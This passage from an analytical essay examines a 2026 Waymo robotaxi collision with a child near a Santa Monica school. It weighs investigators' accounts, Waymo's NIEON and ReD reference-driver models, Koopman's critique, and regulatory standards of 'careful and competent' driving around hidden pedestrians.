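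The recordings are too short to provide the missing rate. Each lasts about nine seconds, so all 33,648 total about 84 hours. At the rate Krook and colleagues assumed for urban roads, one pedestrian in the car's way per 1,000 hours, the recordings would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one case. Finding none is compatible with one dangerous encounter every 28 hours and also with one every 28,000 hours.

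Whether a planner is safe enough to use depends on how often dangerous encounters occur and how often the planner causes a collision in them. Suppose a planner hits the pedestrian in 12% of dangerous encounters. If a car has one such encounter per million km, the planner causes 0.12 collisions per million km. If it has one every 10,000 km, the planner causes 12 collisions over the same distance, but its simulator score is the same.

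## How much caution is owed before anyone appears

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had come out from between two stopped vehicles, which had hidden her from the car. The argument that followed was mostly about how slowly the car should have been going in the seconds before she appeared.

### The collision in Santa Monica

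The fullest description is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates accidents. Its investigators had video from a school security camera and from the car itself. At about 8:30, the car had just let a passenger out in front of the school. With nobody inside, it turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth through its right rear door, moved to its front, and crossed quickly through the gap behind the vehicle ahead, a large Chevrolet SUV.

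The car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The morning was clear and dry. The speed limit there was 25 mph (40 km/h), but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 m earlier.

The road safety agency, NHTSA, gives a different account in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation five days after the crash. In that account, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), is closer to the NTSB version, with vehicles stopped in the opposing lane and an SUV in the travel lane. The NTSB account is probably more reliable on where the vehicles stood, because it came later and draws on the video.

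The difference matters for anyone writing rules, because a rule about parked vehicles would also miss a queue at a stop sign. The two scenes also give different clues, since someone has often just got out of a double-parked car, but people seldom get out of cars queuing at a stop sign. A school at half past eight is an exception, and the Waymo car had itself just dropped off a passenger there.

NHTSA has not announced a conclusion, and NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story from 9 November, mentions NHTSA's investigation of the collision but reports no result. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report in another Waymo case to take 12 to 24 months. On a similar schedule, the report on this collision would come out in 2027 at the earliest.

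### Waymo's argument

Waymo set out its case on 28 January in *A commitment to transparency and road safety*. It first claimed that the girl entered the road suddenly from behind a tall SUV, so nobody could have seen her sooner. The video evidence the NTSB describes supports this.

Waymo says its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and that hard braking cut the car's speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph speed and the braking but gives no impact speed. Only Waymo and the investigators have the data to check how quickly the software responded.

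According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. Waymo concludes that the difference demonstrates the safety benefit of its system.

If the figures are right, the conclusion holds for everything that happened after the child came into view. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who now runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios' *Robot vs. human* that the company should release the video and show what the child was doing before she emerged. But even a perfect reconstruction would not account for approach speed, because the comparison assumes that a human in "this same situation" also arrives at 17 mph.

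### What a slightly lower speed would have changed

A rough estimate of how much that matters uses the 0.3 s delay and 7 m/s² braking from the earlier examples, neither of which comes from the crash data. On those assumptions, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph travels 2.3 m during the delay and 3.6 m while braking, so the girl would have come into view about 5.9 m ahead. The stopping formula gives a highest safe speed of about 16 mph for that distance.

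The calculated speed barely depends on the assumptions, because the same ones are used to estimate the distance and to find the speed. It is still about 16 mph with a delay of 0.5 s, or with braking at 5 m/s².

The same method shows how quickly the human driver Waymo chose would react. If that driver brakes as hard as the car and hits the girl at 14 mph, they must have begun braking only about 0.3 s after the car did, which is quick. A driver with the usual 1.5-second delay would have reached her before braking. The table assumes that the girl appears 5.9 m ahead in every case.

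| Approach speed | Automated car hits her at | Waymo's attentive human hits her at |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit) | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | Stops | 12 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops | 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops | Stops |

A human approaching at 12 mph would have done better than the automated car at 17 mph, despite slower reactions. The lower speed adds less than two seconds over a 30 m queue.

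The place where the limit changed looks rather arbitrary. On these figures, the car was only about 6 m past the end of the 15 mph zone when the girl came into view, and a car still doing 15 mph there would have stopped. The car may well have obeyed the lower limit, since a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s² would take it from 15 to 17 mph in those 6 m, but the NTSB account does not give its speed inside the zone.

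None of this shows that the car was at fault. The girl could just as easily have appeared 3 m ahead, and then even the automated car would have had to be going about 10 mph to stop in time. The formula also leaves out timing. She came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had crossed almost its whole width, and a slightly slower car might have missed her without stopping.

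### Koopman's objection

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) argues that avoiding crashes takes more than fast reactions. The signs of a school drop-off were visible before the girl was. A careful and competent driver slows down on seeing such signs, because a child appearing between vehicles is ordinary at that time and place. Waymo's model covers only what happens once the child is visible, so it cannot show whether the car was already going too fast. Koopman also told Axios that a careful driver might have taken another route.

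Koopman pairs the crash with one from six days earlier, when the driver of a parked vehicle opened a door into the path of a Zoox robotaxi, perhaps injuring a hand. Zoox said that its car identified the opening door and tried to avoid it, but that contact was unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have expected the door to open, for example because someone had just parked in a busy shopping street, and would have slowed or moved over. He admits that nobody outside the company knows whether there was any such clue, since Zoox has not released its video. If the next lane is clear, a car can take precautions against an opening door without slowing, by passing a door's width further out.

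Koopman's point about where the comparison starts seems right, and Waymo's post does not address it. His case against the car is weaker. He wrote before the NTSB published the car's speed and the speed limits, and he acknowledged that nobody knew whether the vehicles had adapted their driving. The Waymo car was going 17 mph, well below the 25 mph limit. It could have been deliberately driving slowly as a precaution, or it could have still been speeding up after its turn. Its target speed would settle the question, but only Waymo's logs can show that.

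Koopman also doesn't say how slow would have been slow enough. The worst-case method from earlier gives a severe limit of 10 km/h, or about 6 mph, for a child who runs at 4 m/s and comes into view 2 m from the car's path. At that speed, the car would take about 11 seconds to pass the queue instead of 4. The extra seven seconds is a reasonable delay outside a school in the morning, but few people would accept it beside every queue in a city.

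### What NIEON measures

Waymo's established benchmark is NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company puts its software and the modelled driver through the same conflicts and compares how often each would collide and how often each would cause an injury. The tests cover the "responder" role, in which somebody else starts the conflict and the car has to respond.

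The modelled driver's response time depends on the ramp-up time, which is roughly how long the evidence of a conflict takes to build up:

response time = b + m × ramp-up time

Researchers fitted b and m to the responses of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. The ramp-up time is short when a child runs out from behind an SUV, so the response is fast, and longer when a car ahead begins to brake gently. Lowering b makes the modelled driver respond faster in every situation, which is like choosing a more alert percentile of the population, so Waymo can make the test as strict as it wants.

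The modelled driver responds only once a conflict has begun, so no setting of b can make it slow down for a queue of cars outside a school. In terms of the OnCue tests, NIEON can be used to judge Reactive encounters but is of little use for Anticipatory ones. Waymo combines it with other methods and criteria when deciding whether its software is ready, but the 14 mph figure compares only reactions and does not account for anticipation.

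### Whether ReD closes the gap

In June 2026, Waymo announced a successor called ReD (Reference Driver) when *Nature Communications* published the company's research with Delft University of Technology. Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a "careful, competent" human driver, which is nearly Koopman's own phrase, and says it can model proactive avoidance, in which a driver anticipates a risk and never gets into the conflict. That would answer the objection if ReD can model such avoidance for people who are hidden.

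ReD belongs to a family of models based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to avoid surprise. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe what appears to be an earlier version of the same research. Their simulated driver goes through the following steps:

1. It estimates the distance and speed of another vehicle from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it grows. Very slow growth goes unnoticed, as it does for people.
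2. It imagines many ways in which the other vehicle might move. It favours those that follow the rules of the road, until the other driver breaks one.
3. It builds up surprise when its current plan looks likely to end badly. Once the surprise passes a threshold, it makes a new plan.
4. It compares a limited number of plans and picks the one that best balances safety, progress and comfort. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes another 0.2 s.

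In one run, a car ahead starts braking, and the simulated driver notices after 0.6 s. The driver's surprise takes another 0.6 s to reach the threshold, and the pedals add 0.2 s, so the driver's car begins to slow 1.4 s after the car ahead started braking.

Schumann and colleagues compared ReD with human drivers in three kinds of conflict: a car braking ahead, an oncoming car drifting into the lane, and a car turning right without giving way. They tuned the model by hand on the first two and kept the same settings for the third. All three involve a vehicle in plain view, with no pedestrian and no blocked view. They also expected the value of gathering information to play little part, because the driver could do little to reduce the uncertainty. These tests therefore provide evidence about how people respond to overt hazards, but not about whether ReD is careful around covert ones.

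Support for the proactive claim comes from the older model by Engström and colleagues, which the announcement names as a predecessor of ReD. They simulated a driver approaching a parked bus at the speed limit of 10 m/s (36 km/h). In one version, the driver believes there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian is behind the bus, and anyone there always steps out. The driver slows before the area behind the bus comes into view and speeds up again once it turns out to be empty. If the driver can also move sideways, the driver shifts left and sees behind the bus about a second sooner.

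In another version, the driver is sure nobody is there and passes at a steady speed close to the limit. The driver doesn't move over either, because a driver who has no doubt gains nothing from a better look. Engström and colleagues compare this false certainty to that of a novice who has not yet learned how often people step out.

So a model of this kind can slow down before anyone appears. But its caution comes entirely from a probability the researchers chose, and 20% is far above any plausible rate for an ordinary parked vehicle. These were also illustrations, with no human drivers for comparison. To judge the Santa Monica crash this way, someone would have to decide how likely it was that a child would step out of that queue. If the answer is close to zero, the reference driver, who prefers to travel at the speed limit, would arrive at 25 mph, and the Waymo car would look excellent by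 comparison. With a higher figure, the reference driver might arrive at 12 mph, and would still count as "ReD" in either case.

The simulation's starting point matters just as much. If the simulation begins when the child comes into view, with the reference driver already at the real car's speed, ReD is a more detailed version of NIEON and does not answer Koopman's objection. Waymo's announcement does not specify when its simulations begin or what the model assumes about hidden people, and it does not apply the model to Santa Monica.

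Such a model is also an awkward standard of care, because Schumann and colleagues tuned theirs to behave as people do, including when people fail. When the oncoming car drifted directly towards the driver, most human participants in the simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of its runs. This match supports the model as a description of human behaviour, but it does not show that the typical participant in a simulator is "careful and competent".

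Outside researchers could settle some of this, because Waymo has released research code for the model under a licence that allows benchmarking in academic publications. They could run the model on a street scene with a queue of cars outside a school, vary the probability it assigns to hidden children from 0 to 20%, and publish the approach speeds.

### Whether real drivers are this careful

Judging by the simulator studies of looking and slowing down, many drivers would not meet Koopman's standard. But none of those studies simulated a school drop-off with a crossing guard and a dozen children in view, where people may drive more carefully. A fair comparison would need the speeds of ordinary drivers on 24th Street at half past eight, which a roadside camera could measure in a week.

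Suppose most drivers pass the queue at 20 mph. Waymo could then truthfully say that its car was more careful than the people around it. That would not answer Koopman's argument, which is about what a driver ought to do. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter essay by a supporter of driving automation, compares three yardsticks for the same crash. The Waymo car did well against the average motorist, an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, and against NIEON. It may have fallen short of a professional, such as a bus driver, whom people already judge more severely than other motorists for hitting a pupil. Since robotaxis carry paying passengers, the professional seems the fairest comparison.

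The essay also takes seriously the objection that "reasonable" caution has no definition before the event, so every crash becomes proof that the car should have been slower. Changing Lanes accepts this in general but not for Santa Monica, where the cues were plain beforehand. Those cues did justify slowing down, but they did not determine an exact speed, and the difference between 16 and 17 mph became important only afterwards.

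Another objection is that companies' explanations after crashes would become rules and then grounds for lawsuits, until robotaxis kept to wide, empty roads. The essay treats this objection as harder to dismiss and proposes that regulators declare in advance that a crash on a complex street does not by itself imply fault. A further objection is that a stricter standard would keep automated cars off the road longer and leave more driving to tired or drunk people. According to the essay, the same reasoning would justify releasing any system that beats the average, however it behaves around children.

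Slowing to 12 mph beside a queue outside a school doesn't require withdrawing any cars. It requires a change to the planner that adds a few seconds to each trip. The argument about delay therefore has force against demands for long proof before release, but very little against lower speeds in a few well-marked places. Changing Lanes takes a similar position, proposing fixed requirements for places such as school zones in operating hours, building sites and the streets around a stadium before and after a match, with disclosure after serious incidents everywhere else.

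### What regulators ask for

NHTSA has officially taken up Koopman's question by investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. That phrase sets no speed or distance, so investigators will have to judge what was appropriate. The agency also plans to examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted limits. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

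In more precise follow-up questions, the agency asked how often Waymo's cars had driven through school zones, how they detect and classify children and groups of children, and how the company determines the speed limit in a school zone. An answer to the first question would help estimate how often children step out near schools. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers.

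Elsewhere, the law tends to set the standard by describing a driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers, and the UN regulation on automated lane keeping uses almost the same words. The phrase does not specify how fast such a driver would pass a queue that may hide a child. The EU regulation is more specific, requiring "risk minimising behaviour" around obstructed pedestrians, but it does not define the term, so a developer could argue that driving at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone already complies.

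If a regulator accepted a model such as ReD as its benchmark for a careful and competent driver, the probability the model assigns to hidden pedestrians would in effect become the legal standard of caution. As with the limits in worst-case planning, the company should not choose that number in private.

The law already has an exact rule for one covert hazard. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights whether or not they can see a child, because a child may be about to cross in front of it. Claims Journal reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations of this rule by Waymo's cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo said that by November 2025 it had fixed the software in every affected vehicle. Most of the incidents NHTSA is now reviewing happened after that, and on 9 November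 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.
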